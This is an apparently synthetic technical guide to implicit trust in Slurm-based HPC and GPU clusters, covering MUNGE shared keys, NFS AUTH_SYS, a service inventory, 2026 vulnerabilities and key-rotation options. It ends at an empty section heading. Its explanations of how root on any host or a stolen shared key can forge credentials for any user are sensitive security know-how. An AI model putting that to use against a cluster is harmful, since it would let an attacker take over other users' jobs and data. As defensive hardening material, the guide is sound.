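# Implicit trust in HPC and GPU cluster software: how to find it, replace it and limit its reach

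## How a cluster works and what its parts accept as proof of identity

A high-performance computing (HPC) cluster is a group of servers, called nodes, that work on the same calculations over a fast private network. Universities and laboratories use clusters to run simulations, and companies use clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) to train AI models. Users log in to a few login nodes to prepare jobs, and compute nodes run them. A program called a scheduler decides which compute nodes each job gets, and when. On many clusters the scheduler is Slurm, which began at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the early 2000s.

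The nodes run Linux, which identifies each user by a number, the UID, and each group of users by another, the GID. UID 0 belongs to root, the administrator account, which can read any local file and act as any local user. A request from a program on one node to a program on another usually carries a UID. Much cluster software accepts that UID as genuine simply because the request came from inside the cluster.

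We use one example cluster throughout. It has 512 compute nodes with GPUs, 2 login nodes, a Slurm controller host, an accounting host and a file server, for a total of 517 machines on one private network. Only the login nodes also have an address reachable from outside. The file server holds the home directories and training data, which the 514 login and compute nodes access over NFS (Network File System).

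### A training job from login to exit

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 16 of the compute nodes, each with 8 GPUs. She connects to a login node over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, and proves who she is with a password or a cryptographic key. The login node's operating system then marks every program she starts with her UID, say 20417, and she doesn't have to prove her identity again at any later step.

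She submits her job with the command `sbatch`, which contacts slurmctld, Slurm's controller, on port 6817. To show the controller whose job it is, `sbatch` first requests a credential from MUNGE, a small service on the login node. The credential is a short-lived message that contains her UID and GID and is protected by a key that the cluster's hosts share. The controller passes it to the MUNGE service on its own host and accepts the UID that service returns as the sender's identity. According to MUNGE's documentation, the user has already logged on to the login node, so the other programs need only a reliable way to learn her UID and GID.

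The job waits in a queue until 16 nodes are free. Each compute node runs Slurm's agent, slurmd, and the controller then contacts the agent on the first of the 16 at port 6818. The agent runs as root because it starts work for other users, as Jette and Grondona explain in *SLURM*, their paper on the original design. slurmd sets up the environment, switches to UID 20417 and runs the researcher's script.

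Her script calls `srun`, the command that starts a program on all the job's nodes at once. SchedMD's *Network Configuration Guide*, from the company that develops Slurm, sets out the exchange that follows:

1. `srun` asks the controller for a job step, meaning one parallel program within the job.
2. The controller returns a step credential. In the original design this names the user, the job, the step, the nodes and an expiry time.
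3. `srun` opens network ports on which it will receive the program's output.
4. `srun` sends the step credential and the details of the task to slurmd, and the agents pass the request on among themselves where the job is large.
5. Each agent starts a helper process, slurmstepd, which connects back to `srun` and launches the program.

Because the agent can check the step credential by itself, it need not call the controller about every request.

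The program now runs as 128 cooperating processes, called ranks, one for each GPU. When the ranks read training data, each node's operating system sends read requests to the file server. In the common NFS mode, AUTH_SYS, the node fills in the UID and GIDs on each request, and the server checks file permissions against those numbers without verifying them.

The ranks also have to communicate with one another. In PyTorch, a library many researchers use to write their models, one rank opens a port where the others register and get each other's addresses. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, then carries the results of each training step between the GPUs. Older scientific codes use MPI, the Message Passing Interface, for the same purpose. On a large cluster, most of this traffic travels by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without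 involving its operating system. The libraries that connect the ranks do little or nothing to verify who is at the other end. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* warns that its distributed functions accept connections from anywhere, and gives performance as the reason.

When the program ends, slurmstepd notifies `srun`, `srun` notifies the controller, and the controller confirms with the agents that no process is left before it frees the nodes. The controller also reports to slurmdbd, the accounting service, on port 6819. The accounting service writes the record to a database, which listens on port 3306 and runs on the same host in the example cluster.

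### Why the software treats many machines as one

The design goes back to the 1990s, when researchers began to build supercomputers from ordinary PCs. They called such a machine a Beowulf, after one that NASA built. Radajewski and Eadline (1998), in *Beowulf HOWTO*, describe it as behaving like a single machine rather than a room full of workstations. They treat a node as a package of processor and memory that an administrator plugs into the cluster, like a memory module into a circuit board. Their simplest example is two Linux computers that share the `/home` directory over NFS and trust each other to run remote commands. The compute nodes typically have private addresses, and only the server node has a second network card for the outside network.

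Relying on UIDs works well inside one computer because the operating system starts every process and tracks its UID, so no further proof is needed. A Beowulf cluster extended this arrangement to computers connected by a network. It worked as long as one administrator controlled every operating system on the network and nobody else could connect a machine.

Early software used reserved ports as a rudimentary check. On Linux and other Unix systems, only root can open connections from low-numbered ports, so a service treated a request from one of these ports as coming from root on some machine and accepted whatever UID it contained. Jette and Grondona describe this as the historical method and say they dropped it because the ports are scarce and the programs that use them need root privileges, which is dangerous in itself. According to the MUNGE documentation, a more basic fault is that the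 receiving program cannot tell whether the user's identity is authentic.

Slurm's designers attached a credential to every message. They state in their paper that Slurm does not assume its networks are physically secure, but does assume that the whole cluster lies within a single administrative domain with a common user base. The design therefore still relies on trusted hosts.

That second assumption fits fewer clusters now. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes the experience of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which has run shared clusters for more than two decades. Users often come from several organizations with different rules. Nearly all of them write code, mostly without training in software development, so new and faulty programs run beside other people's data. Outsiders also attack clusters. In May 2020 they broke into HPC centres in several European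 countries, and centres in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom went offline.

People usually defend the old design on performance grounds. Prout and colleagues point out that a few extra milliseconds make no difference to a web page but can badly slow an MPI job when they delay an RDMA transfer. They also say that many security measures don't reduce performance at all. Performance is therefore a stronger objection to checks on traffic between ranks than to checks on job submission. Ranks exchange data continually during training, so checking every message would slow it noticeably. A job is submitted only once, and nobody would notice if its check took a few milliseconds longer.

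Current installation guides still describe much the same kind of cluster. *Slurm*, a chapter in the HPC documentation from the Linux vendor SUSE, strongly recommends that all compute nodes share users' home directories over the network and tells administrators to put the same MUNGE key on every node.

### The zero-trust principle

Zero trust starts from the opposite assumption. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It states that "network location alone does not imply trust." A request from inside the private network must meet the same requirements as one from outside. The system has to authenticate it (establish who is asking) and authorize it (decide whether that party may have what it asks for). Machines should behave as if an attacker were already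 on the network.

Rose and colleagues use the term "implicit trust zone" for an area in which everyone is trusted because they passed the same checkpoint. Their example is an airport, where passengers go through security once and then mix freely with staff and crew in the boarding area. In the example cluster, the checkpoint is the SSH login and the boarding area is everything behind it. The cluster is somewhat less strict than the airport, because an airline checks the boarding pass again at the gate, whereas an NFS server in AUTH_SYS mode accepts the UID as given.

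NIST wrote its zero trust publication for government agencies and businesses with branch offices and remote staff, and a cluster operator cannot adopt all of it unchanged. Under one tenet, the organization grants access to each resource separately, so that authenticating to one does not give access to another. Applying this to every message between ranks would run into the performance problem. But NIST calls its tenets an ideal, says that uncertainty can be reduced but not eliminated, and asks for smaller trust zones without loss of availability and with as little delay as possible. It also expects most organizations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence.

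This makes the principle measurable on a cluster, because an administrator can check how many machines would accept a false claim made on one of them. At worst, the trust zone covers all 517 machines. A realistic aim is a zone no larger than the nodes of one job, where the ranks trust each other because they belong to the same user.

### Identification and authentication

Whether a service meets the zero-trust rule depends on the difference between authentication and identification, which cluster documentation often blurs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is rewriting the security rules for version 4 of NFS. The working draft, *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols* (Noveck, 2026), defines authentication as reliably determining that whoever makes a request is who they claim to be, and identification as supplying an identity without any evidence that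 it is accurate. The draft is not yet a standard, but the June 2026 revision, Noveck's *Nfsv4 Security*, keeps both definitions word for word.

AUTH_SYS identifies users without authenticating them. The server accepts the identity a client sends without checking it, much as a receptionist might accept a name in a guest book without asking for a passport. Noveck notes that the confusion between identification and authentication probably arose because the protocol calls all its modes "authentication flavors", including those that only identify the user and one that does neither. Earlier NFS standards even listed AUTH_SYS as an optional means of authentication, which the draft now treats as a mistake. The working group is still reluctant to forbid a mode in such wide use. Under the proposed wording, clients should not use it unless the server can authenticate the client machine and the connection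 protects requests from alteration on the way.

Authorization compares an identity with the service's access rules, but it doesn't detect whether the identity is false. Suppose only UID 20417 may read one of the researcher's files. If a request contains that UID, the permission check correctly finds a match and the server sends the file, even if someone else wrote the number into the request. An auditor who looks only at file permissions will miss this problem because the permissions are correct.

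Noveck distinguishes the peer, the machine or program that sends a request, from the principal, the user on whose behalf it is sent. A server can authenticate one without authenticating the other. Mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity, usually with certificates, lets a file server verify that it is talking to compute node 37. If node 37 then sends AUTH_SYS requests, the server must still trust the node to identify the user. Mutual TLS is worth having because it keeps unknown machines out, but it does not stop root on node 37 from sending requests as any user.

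### Shared keys and key pairs

Services that require proof of identity usually rely on a cryptographic key, and the type of key determines who can produce that proof.

With a symmetric key, the same secret makes a message and checks it. MUNGE works this way: one key, identical on every host, both creates credentials and validates them. Every machine that needs to check a credential can therefore also make one, for any user. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* lists where the key has to be: on the machines that run slurmctld, slurmdbd and slurmd, and on every host from which users submit jobs. In the example cluster that comes to

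1 controller + 1 accounting host + 512 compute nodes + 2 login nodes = 516 copies.

The NFS server requires no key. Slurm has offered its own replacement for MUNGE since version 23.11, but it also uses a symmetric key shared by all hosts, so switching to it doesn't change the number of keys. MUNGE is still the usual choice. According to Slurm's *Changes in 26.05.0rc1*, the notes for a 2026 release, the installation packages make MUNGE optional but still install it by default.

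In a key pair, the private key signs a message, and the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one. Slurm's original design used a key pair for step credentials. The controller signed each credential with its private key, and slurmd on the compute nodes verified it with the controller's public key. An intruder who copied every file on a compute node could have checked step credentials but not forged them. The MUNGE setup that SchedMD documents today also uses MUNGE for step credentials, so they rely on the shared key.

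Some rough arithmetic shows what the number of copies does. Assume that each host has a 0.1% chance per year that an intruder becomes root on it, and that the hosts fail independently. A private key on one host then has a 0.1% chance of theft. For a key with 516 copies, the chance that at least one leaks is

1 − 0.999<sup>516</sup> ≈ 40%.

The 0.1% figure is invented, and hosts are unlikely to be compromised independently, because compute nodes normally run identical software and one flaw tends to expose them all together. This correlation lowers the chance of a leak in any given year below 40%, but the shared key is still at least as exposed as the weakest host that holds it.

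Key pairs give no protection if an intruder reaches the machine that holds the private key, and each machine that checks signatures must already have the genuine public key. Signing also takes more computation than a symmetric check, but the difference is too small to matter at job launch.

### The inventory

Securing a cluster starts with a list of every service that accepts requests. For each one the administrator writes down four answers:

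- Who connects to it?
- What identity does the caller claim?
- What evidence supports the claim?
- Who else could produce that evidence?

Installation documents tend to cover the first three. The last usually takes some thought, because it depends on where keys and passwords are stored and who has root access there.

An administrator can find the services by listing the listening ports on one machine of each type. Nobody opened some of these ports deliberately; according to SUSE, installing its Slurm package opens ports 6817, 6818 and 6819 automatically. Compute nodes need to be checked while a parallel job is running, because the ports of `srun` and PyTorch exist only then. `srun` picks its ports at random unless the administrator sets a range. The administrator has to add MUNGE by hand because it listens on a local socket with no network port, and RDMA connections because, once established,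 they do not appear in the operating system's list.

For the example cluster the inventory looks like this. It assumes NFS with AUTH_SYS and no firewall between the nodes.

| Service and where it listens | Who connects | Identity claimed | Evidence | Who else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH on the 2 login nodes, port 22 | Users, from outside | Account name | Password or SSH key, with a second factor if the site requires one | Anyone who has stolen the user's secrets |
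| SSH on the 512 compute nodes, port 22 | Users and administrators, from the login nodes | Account name | SSH key, often kept in the home directory | Anyone who can read or change that home directory |
| MUNGE on 516 hosts, local socket | Programs on the same host | UID and GID | The operating system's record of who runs the program | Root on that host |
| slurmctld on the controller, port 6817 | User commands, slurmd, slurmdbd | UID and GID | MUNGE credential | Anyone who can read one of the 516 copies of the key |
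| slurmd on the 512 compute nodes, port 6818 | slurmctld, `srun`, other slurmd agents | UID and GID, and the right to use the node | MUNGE credential and step credential | Anyone who can read one of the 516 copies |
| slurmdbd on the accounting host, port 6819 | slurmctld and reporting commands | UID and GID | MUNGE credential | Anyone who can read one of the 516 copies |
| Database on the accounting host, port 3306 | slurmdbd | Database account | Password | Anyone who can read slurmdbd's configuration file |
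| `srun`, on changing ports during a job | slurmstepd on the job's nodes | Membership of the job step | Part of the step credential's signature | Root on the job's nodes, and anyone who can read one of the 516 copies |
| NFS on the file server, port 2049 | The 514 login and compute nodes | UID and GIDs | None for the user; a network address for the node | Root on any of the 514 nodes, and any machine that takes over one of their addresses |
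| PyTorch's meeting point, on one node during a job | The job's ranks | Rank number | None | Any process that can reach the port |
| MPI and NCCL connections between ranks | Other ranks | Rank number | No cryptographic proof | A process that can reach the port and imitate a rank |

The entry for `srun` follows Jette and Grondona's description of the original design. Prout and colleagues report that MPI implementations do not authenticate ranks, and that attempts to add security have had few users. A real site will have more entries, for example for the directory server that distributes accounts, the monitoring system and the management controllers built into each server.

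The right-hand column varies widely. The database password is stored on one machine, while three of Slurm's services depend directly on a secret with 516 copies. NFS requires no stolen secret, because root on a node can put any UID into a request. Root squash, a common server setting, blocks only UID 0. PyTorch's port is open to any user who can reach it, even without root.

How urgent a problem is depends on what the claimed identity may do as well as on how weak the evidence is. An unauthorized process that joins a PyTorch job gets only the privileges of the user who runs it. A forged MUNGE credential can name root, and Slurm lets root cancel any job, change the configuration and submit work as any other user. So it helps to note the claimed identity's privileges beside each line. The lines also affect one another, since a secret taken through one service may be the evidence that another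 accepts.

The figure of 516 counts only running hosts. If the compute nodes boot from a common disk image, that image probably contains the MUNGE key, and the configuration management server, its code repository and every backup of either may contain it too. Anyone who can read the key in any of those places also belongs in the right-hand column, even without an account on the cluster.

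## How Slurm uses the shared MUNGE key

The researcher's `sbatch` command relies on the MUNGE key before her request leaves the login node, although neither she nor `sbatch` can read it. The key belongs to munged, a background service that runs on each of the 516 hosts. MUNGE's installation guide recommends running munged under an unprivileged account and letting only that account read the key file. Root can read it too, so two accounts on every host can read the key.

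### From `sbatch` to the controller

`sbatch` requests a credential from munged through a local socket, which only connects programs on the same machine. `sbatch` does not have to identify its user, because on Linux a service can get the UID and GID of the program at the other end of the socket from the kernel. The OpenSSH source file *bsd getpeereid* shows how short that request is. The kernel attached UID 20417 to the researcher's programs when she logged in. She cannot change it, so munged can rely on it as long as nobody has tampered with the kernel.

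munged then builds the credential. The table follows a description of the format by MUNGE (2005). The format has since moved from version 2 to version 3, but MUNGE's current decoding tool still lists the same identity, time and restriction fields.

| Field | Content | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Version and algorithm types | The format, cipher, compression and integrity check in use | No |
| Security realm | A name for the group of hosts that share the key | No |
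| Initialization vector | A value that starts the encryption | No |
| Message authentication code (MAC) | The integrity check over the whole credential | No |
| Salt | 64 bits that make each credential different | Yes |
| Origin address | The host that made the credential | Yes |
| Encode time | The time on that host's clock | Yes |
| Time to live | The credential's lifetime in seconds | Yes |
| UID and GID | The user and group of the requesting program | Yes |
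| UID and GID restrictions | The only user or group that may decode the credential | Yes |
| Payload | Any data that the requesting program adds | Yes |

Most of the security comes from the MAC, a short value that munged computes from the key and the credential's contents. If the contents change, the MAC no longer matches. Encryption only hides the fields from people who see the credential in transit. According to Dunlap's *munge defs*, the source file that holds the program's settings, MUNGE by default uses SHA-256 for the MAC and AES with a 128-bit key for encryption. Finally, munged converts the result to plain text, which any network protocol can carry.

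`sbatch` attaches this text to the job request and sends both to slurmctld. The controller passes the credential to the munged on its own host, which makes four checks in the order that MUNGE's manual gives:

1. The MAC must match the contents.
2. Any UID or GID restriction must allow the program that is asking.
3. The credential must not be older than its time to live.
4. This host must not have decoded the same credential before.

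If all four succeed, munged returns the UID, the GID and the payload. The part of Slurm that handles MUNGE, *auth_munge.c* (Grondona), stores the UID and GID as the sender's identity, and slurmctld has no other evidence of who submitted the job.

### Clocks and copied credentials

A credential lasts five minutes by default. The program requesting it can ask for up to an hour, and an administrator can lower that limit. The receiving host checks the sender's timestamp against its own clock, so the two clocks must agree to within the credential's lifetime. Valid credentials look expired if the receiver's clock is too far ahead, and appear to come from the future if it is too far behind. MUNGE calls the second case "rewound", and Slurm then logs a suggestion to check the clocks. Setting a host's clock back also makes it accept credentials that should have expired, so the service that sets the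 cluster's clocks belongs in the inventory.

The fourth check works only within a single host, because each munged records only the credentials it has decoded itself. MUNGE's manual warns that several hosts can decode the same credential before it expires. In the example cluster, someone who copied a credential in transit could present it to hundreds of other hosts within five minutes. MUNGE's overview suggests that programs put the destination's address in the payload so that the credential works on only one host.

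Slurm limits reuse in two other ways. The first is to restrict each credential to the UID that should receive it. openSUSE's *Prevent_credential_abuse.patch* added this restriction in response to CVE-2022-29500, a publicly known security flaw. Suppose a Slurm daemon sends a message to a program that the researcher controls. The credential on that message may name root, and without the restriction she could forward it to another node and pass as root there. With the restriction, only her UID, 20417, can decode the credential, so a daemon running as root on the other node can't read it.

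MUNGE has a compile-time option that lets root decode every credential, which would defeat this protection. Slurm's daemons therefore check for this option when they start. Each daemon creates a credential for a UID one higher than its own, tries to decode it, and reports an error if the decoding succeeds.

The other limit is a hash, a short fingerprint of the message the credential belongs to, which prevents someone from reusing the credential with a different message. OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2023-49935* (2023) describes a slurmd flaw in Slurm 23.02 and 23.11 that let attackers bypass the hashes and reuse credentials that named root. It rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

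### Which requests slurmd obeys

Because slurmd runs as root, it is important to restrict who can send it requests. It accepts requests such as launching a batch script only from UID 0 and the UID of the account that runs the controller (`SlurmUser` in Slurm's configuration).

An exchange on the Slurm users' mailing list in February 2025 illustrates the rule. Steven Jones, an administrator, had found a log entry about a "security violation" by UID 12002, which had only sent a ping to check that the node was up. Another member, Chris, quoted the code behind the message and suggested that Slurm was running under an account other than the configured one, or that SlurmUser had different UIDs on different machines. MUNGE had probably worked correctly. The credential was genuine, but slurmd did not treat the UID in it as authorized.

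The function that Chris quoted takes only the UID as input, so it does not consider which machine sent the request. Node 12 therefore treats a command from UID 0 on compute node 37 the same as a command from the controller. The credential does contain an origin address, which Slurm saves in case a later check needs it, but a munged setting can change this address, and anyone with the key can write any address there.

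Ordinary users need slurmd too, because `srun` contacts it to start their programs. UID 20417 is not one of the two privileged numbers, so `srun` must also present the step credential that the controller issued. Slurm's source code calls this a job credential. MUNGE's credential identifies the sender of a request, and the job credential shows what that sender may run and where. According to Grondona, in *cred.h*, it contains:

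- the job and step numbers, and the user's UID and GID
- the nodes that belong to the job and to the step
- the processor cores, memory and GPUs that the job may use on those nodes
- the job's start and end times, and its account and partition (the queue it ran from).

slurmd checks that the signature is valid and that the job credential has not expired, and it refuses one that the system has revoked or that someone has already used. The default window is 120 seconds, which is less than half the default life of a MUNGE credential. It still has to be long enough for the launch request to reach every node, because the agents pass the request along in a tree. If each agent forwards to *w* others, the request needs the smallest depth *d* for which

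*w*<sup>*d*</sup> ≥ number of nodes.

With *w* = 16, the researcher's 16 nodes need one level. A job on all 512 nodes needs three, since 16² is only 256. At 10 seconds per level, three levels take 30 seconds. The rest of the window covers loading the user's environment and running the site's preparation scripts. Administrators of larger or slower clusters can extend the window.

### What the signature proves

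The signature on a job credential is a MUNGE credential whose payload is a copy of the job credential. slurmd has its local munged decode the signature, then checks that the decoded UID is 0 or SlurmUser's and that the payload matches the job credential byte for byte (Grondona, *cred_munge.c*).

This prevents the researcher from using more resources than the controller allocated to her. She could edit her job credential to add a seventeenth node or double her memory, and munged would wrap the edited version. But slurmd would reject the credential because the wrapper would contain her UID, 20417.

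A valid MUNGE signature doesn't prove that the controller issued the job credential. Root on any of the 516 hosts can get a credential with UID 0 from the local munged, and slurmd accepts it as a signature. Root doesn't need to read the key to do this. The key pair in Slurm's original design didn't have this weakness, and an older version of Slurm's source code still contains separate functions for reading the private signing key and the public verification key.

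### Why a key that checks can also forge

The reason lies in how a MAC works. Call the key *K* and the contents of the credential *m*. The sending host computes

*t* = MAC(*K*, *m*)

and sends *m* and *t* together. The receiving host computes MAC(*K*, *m*) again from the contents it received and accepts them if the result equals *t*. Both hosts do the same calculation with the same key, so the receiving host can also compute a correct *t* for contents of its own choosing, including contents that state UID 0.

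On a healthy host, munged writes only the UID that the kernel reports. The key doesn't enforce this limit, so someone with a copy can use a different program to create a credential with any UID. The remaining checks don't stop this, because the forger also fills in the time, the restriction and the origin address, and no host has seen the new credential before.

A stolen key is also worse than control of one node. An intruder with root on a node can obtain credentials for any user there, but only until the administrator shuts the node down. A copy of the key works on any machine that can reach Slurm's ports until the site changes the key on all its hosts.

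The strength of a key also depends on how the site made it. MUNGE's older installation guide lists hashing a password as one option. Any user can obtain a credential and test guessed passwords against it for as long as they like, so such a key is only as strong as the password. The current tool, mungekey, creates a 128-byte key by default. If a cluster has kept the same key through years of reinstallations and nobody knows how it was made, the site should replace it.

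### The February 2026 leak in MUNGE

Dunlap (2026), in *CVE-2026-25506*, announced on 10 February that any local user might be able to extract the key. Until then, people usually assumed that an intruder needed root or munged's own account. A malformed message could make munged write past the end of a memory buffer and then leak the MAC subkey, the part of the key material it uses to verify credentials. Anyone who has this subkey can forge credentials for any user, including root according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

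The flaw affects versions 0.5 to 0.5.17, and version 0.5.18 fixes it. Debian's 2009 release shipped version 0.5.8, so the faulty code had been in use for at least 17 years when Titouan Lazard of the security company LEXFO found the flaw during an audit. Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, rated its severity 7.7 out of 10 and knew of no attacks that used it.

Version numbers can mislead an auditor. Debian's *CVE-2026-25506* page lists fixed packages that still have numbers such as 0.5.15 and 0.5.16, because Debian added the fix to the older versions it supports. An auditor has to compare the full package number with the distributor's list and confirm that each host restarted munged after the update, because a service that started before the update keeps running the old code.

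Wickberg, who directs system software for Slurm at NVIDIA, told sites to treat the flaw as a local-root exploit, which turns an ordinary account into root. This is a better guide to its urgency than the score. An attacker needs only an account on one host, which every cluster user has, to gain root's authority over Slurm on every host in the cluster. Sites already using Slurm's own authentication, auth/slurm, were not affected. Wickberg advised the others against switching as an emergency measure, because a site cannot safely change the authentication method while jobs are running.

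The maintainers disagreed about whether sites should change the key. Wickberg recommended against it for sites that updated and restarted munged promptly, since Slurm has no safe way to replace the key on a running cluster. Dunlap told sites to schedule maintenance and generate new keys after the update. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, also recommended new keys as a precaution and warned that replacing them requires stopping munged everywhere.

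Dunlap's advice is the safer of the two for a cluster with many users. A prompt update protects against people who learned of the flaw from the announcement, but not against anyone who found it earlier. A forged credential passes every check, so the receiving host's log would look normal. A small group that trusts all its users could reasonably wait for its next planned shutdown.

OSG's notice also says that the issue applies only to sites that run Slurm with MUNGE. Dunlap's announcement covers every service that relies on MUNGE, so a site that uses MUNGE with a different scheduler may still be affected.

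### The August 2026 fixes in Slurm

Six months later, Wickberg announced fixes to Slurm itself, listed under eight CVE numbers, in versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8 and 25.05.9. Customers with support contracts had heard about them on 19 August and could request patches.

CVE-2026-65107 concerns `sbcast`, a command that copies a file to local storage on every node in a job. It uses its own credential, which names the job step, the user, the nodes and an expiry time. `sbcast` can also send shared objects, the library files that a program loads when it starts, but Slurm didn't verify the credential for these. The older source code in Grondona's *cred_munge.c* shows how easily this can happen. The function that unpacks an `sbcast` credential checks its expiry and signature only if the calling code requests it. Otherwise it returns the contents unchecked, in much the same form as checked contents.

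The other fixes have less to do with authentication. Several prevent crashes or memory errors in slurmd and slurmstepd when they receive malformed data. CVE-2026-65139 covers cluster names and other values that were unsafe to use in accounting database queries. CVE-2026-65140 let an operator, a user with limited administrative rights, alter the accounts of full administrators. Better authentication would not have prevented this, because Slurm had correctly identified the operator but allowed too much.

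### Flaws in code and consequences of the design

An administrator can tell a flaw from a consequence of the design by asking whether bug-free software would still allow the same thing. A correct version of Slurm verifies the credential for a shared object, so CVE-2026-65107 was a flaw in the code, and the update fixes it. The missing check did not expose a key, so the site has no secret to replace after the update, but it may want to review what users copied to its nodes beforehand.

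Root on a compute node can read the MUNGE key, even on a fully updated cluster. No update will change this, because every host has to hold the key. A vulnerability scanner won't report it, because the software is working as designed.

CVE-2026-25506 let an ordinary user extract the MUNGE key from one host, and the shared-key design made that key valid for every user on all 516 hosts. If compute nodes had held only a public key for checking job credentials, the same memory error there would have revealed nothing useful for forging them. Version 0.5.18 fixes the bug, but another memory error in munged, or in any other program that runs as root, could expose the shared key again.

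### What MUNGE does well

MUNGE's design is reasonable for its original purpose, which was to replace reserved ports with something that could prove a UID. An ordinary user cannot impersonate another user anywhere in the cluster, as long as every host's root account is in trusted hands and munged has no flaw that leaks the key. Users' programs need no special privileges to carry the credential or pass it on, and it can go through untrusted programs because any alteration invalidates it. This protects against the most likely kind of abuse in a cluster with one administrator and many users who might be curious or careless.

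MUNGE also scales well because each host makes and checks credentials itself, so there is no central server to fail or become overloaded when 512 nodes start a job together. The local service, munged, can still fall behind. It starts with two worker threads, and if it is busy, Slurm retries 20 times at intervals of a tenth of a second. If the retries fail, Slurm gives an error message suggesting ten threads, which is a simple change on one host.

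If every host had its own key pair, the theft of one key would endanger only that host. But the administrator would have to create and protect 516 private keys, and every host would need a trustworthy list of the public ones. MUNGE needs only one key file, identical on every host, which an administrator can distribute in minutes. That convenience is a large part of why MUNGE is still the usual choice, but because every host shares the key, one careless copy of the file exposes the whole cluster.

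## Rotating or replacing Slurm's shared key and adding TLS

A site worried about its shared MUNGE key has six options and can combine several of them. None of them stops root on any of the example cluster's 516 hosts from claiming to be any user. They differ mainly in how quickly the site can make a stolen key useless and how much an eavesdropper on the network can learn.

| Choice | What improves | Who can forge a user's identity afterwards |
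|---|---|---|
| Keep MUNGE and protect its key | Fewer stray copies | Root on any of the 516 hosts, and anyone with a copy of the key |
| Replace the MUNGE key | Old copies stop working | The same, except people who have only the old key |
| Move to auth/slurm, Slurm's own replacement for MUNGE (since 23.11) | munged is no longer needed | Root on any of the 516 hosts, and anyone with a copy of the Slurm key |
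| Use a `slurm.jwks` file with several keys (since 24.05) | The site can change keys while jobs run | The same, but a stolen key works only until it expires |
| Encrypt Slurm's traffic with TLS (since 25.05) | Eavesdroppers can't copy credentials or read job data | The same as without TLS |
| Accept JSON Web Tokens from clients | Some clients need no copy of the cluster key | The same, plus anyone with the key that signs the tokens |

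### Keeping MUNGE

Keeping MUNGE requires no downtime and is reasonable if the administrator can account for every copy of the key, including those in disk images and backups. Machines that no longer submit jobs should not keep a copy of the key.

The key's length also needs checking, because SchedMD's documented command requests 1,024 bytes from `/dev/random` but can return far fewer. In the support ticket *How to get started with auth/slurm?*, Nielsen (2024), who runs a cluster at the Technical University of Denmark, reported that five runs in a row on a Rocky Linux 8 system produced 156, 108, 104, 44 and finally 8 characters of encoded text. Eight characters hold at most 6 bytes. Nielsen prefers `/dev/urandom`, which returned the full amount every time. Checking the key file's size is enough to catch the problem.

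### Why changing the key interrupts jobs

munged works with one key at a time. If a host with the new key receives a credential made with the old one, the integrity check fails, and the same happens in the other direction. An administrator can't replace 516 files at the same instant, so for a while some hosts would reject messages from others. The controller couldn't start or cancel jobs on some nodes, and those nodes couldn't report that a job had finished. A script already running on one of them might fail at its next `srun`. The calculations themselves would continue at first, but the controller eventually treats a node it can't reach as down and gives up on its jobs.

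The safe procedure is therefore to drain the cluster by starting no new jobs and waiting for the running ones to end. The administrator then stops Slurm and munged everywhere, replaces the key, starts munged, checks that one host can decode another's credential, and starts Slurm again.

On a GPU cluster the waiting is expensive. Suppose jobs may run for up to 48 hours and the nodes become free at an even rate over that period. Each node then stands idle for 24 hours on average, which comes to

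512 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 98,304 GPU-hours.

The real loss is usually smaller, because the scheduler can fill the gaps with short jobs if the site announces the maintenance in advance.

Changing the authentication type also requires a drained cluster. SchedMD warns that user commands would otherwise switch to the new type while the running daemons still expected the old one. Slurm can't support both types during a transition because its `AuthType` setting takes only one value. Ethan Simmons of SchedMD, who answered Nielsen's ticket, recommended trying the change on a separate test cluster first.

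### Whether to change the key after CVE-2026-25506

These limits explain the conflicting advice that sites received after the February 2026 leak in MUNGE. Wickberg (2026), in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, suggested a new key only for sites worried that someone had already taken the old one. OSG recommended that every site replace its key, but let each choose the date based on its tolerance for risk and disruption.

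OSG's advice is the better long-term policy, because a site whose key was stolen may never have reason to suspect it. Wickberg's advice makes more sense for the first few days, when a hurried key change could do more damage than the flaw.

Sites could update the software at once and change the key later. Several administrators who replied to Wickberg had updated munged on running clusters without harming jobs. One, Paul Edmon, planned to change the key at the next regular maintenance. RWTH Aachen's *Security Update and Cluster Maintenance for Munge* (2026), posted the day after the flaw became public, announced a maintenance period specifically to change the key. Until then, the university asked users to look for unknown jobs under their names and offered to suspend job submission for accounts with extremely sensitive data. These precautions are sensible but incomplete, because someone with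 the key can also send requests straight to slurmd, and those might never appear in a job list.

For most shared clusters, Edmon's plan is a good compromise. A stolen MUNGE key doesn't expire, so the site should set a date for the change. Signs of misuse, or data whose loss would be very harmful, would justify draining the cluster at once.

### auth/slurm

A site that has to drain its cluster to install a new MUNGE key can use the same downtime to move to `auth/slurm`. The administrator changes two settings, `AuthType` for messages and `CredType` for job credentials, and distributes a new key file.

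The part of Slurm that replaces munged has the name SACK, short for Slurm Auth and Cred Kiosk. Like munged, it issues credentials to programs on its own host and checks the ones that arrive. slurmctld, slurmdbd and slurmd each run SACK internally. A login node runs none of these, so it needs a small separate service called sackd. According to SchedMD, the key has to be on every machine that runs one of the four programs:

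1 slurmctld + 1 slurmdbd + 512 slurmd + 2 sackd = 516 copies.

Like MUNGE, auth/slurm uses a symmetric key, so a host that can check a credential can also forge one. According to the documentation, each key in `slurm.jwks` must have the type `oct`, which means a symmetric key, and the algorithm HS256, a message authentication code based on SHA-256. An administrator therefore can't configure auth/slurm to use key pairs.

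Moving to auth/slurm removes munged and any flaws in it, including the one from February, but it may expose the key to attacks over the network. munged has no network port, whereas slurmd, which handles the key under auth/slurm, accepts connections from other machines. A memory error in slurmd could in principle reveal the key to someone without an account on the node, and Slurm's August 2026 fixes covered memory errors in slurmd.

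Distributing the key is no easier than with MUNGE. Many sites run Slurm in "configless" mode, in which nodes fetch their configuration from the controller, but not the key. Simmons explained to Nielsen that the key file is equivalent to a password and that some sites have rules about sending such secrets.

### Changing keys with `slurm.jwks`

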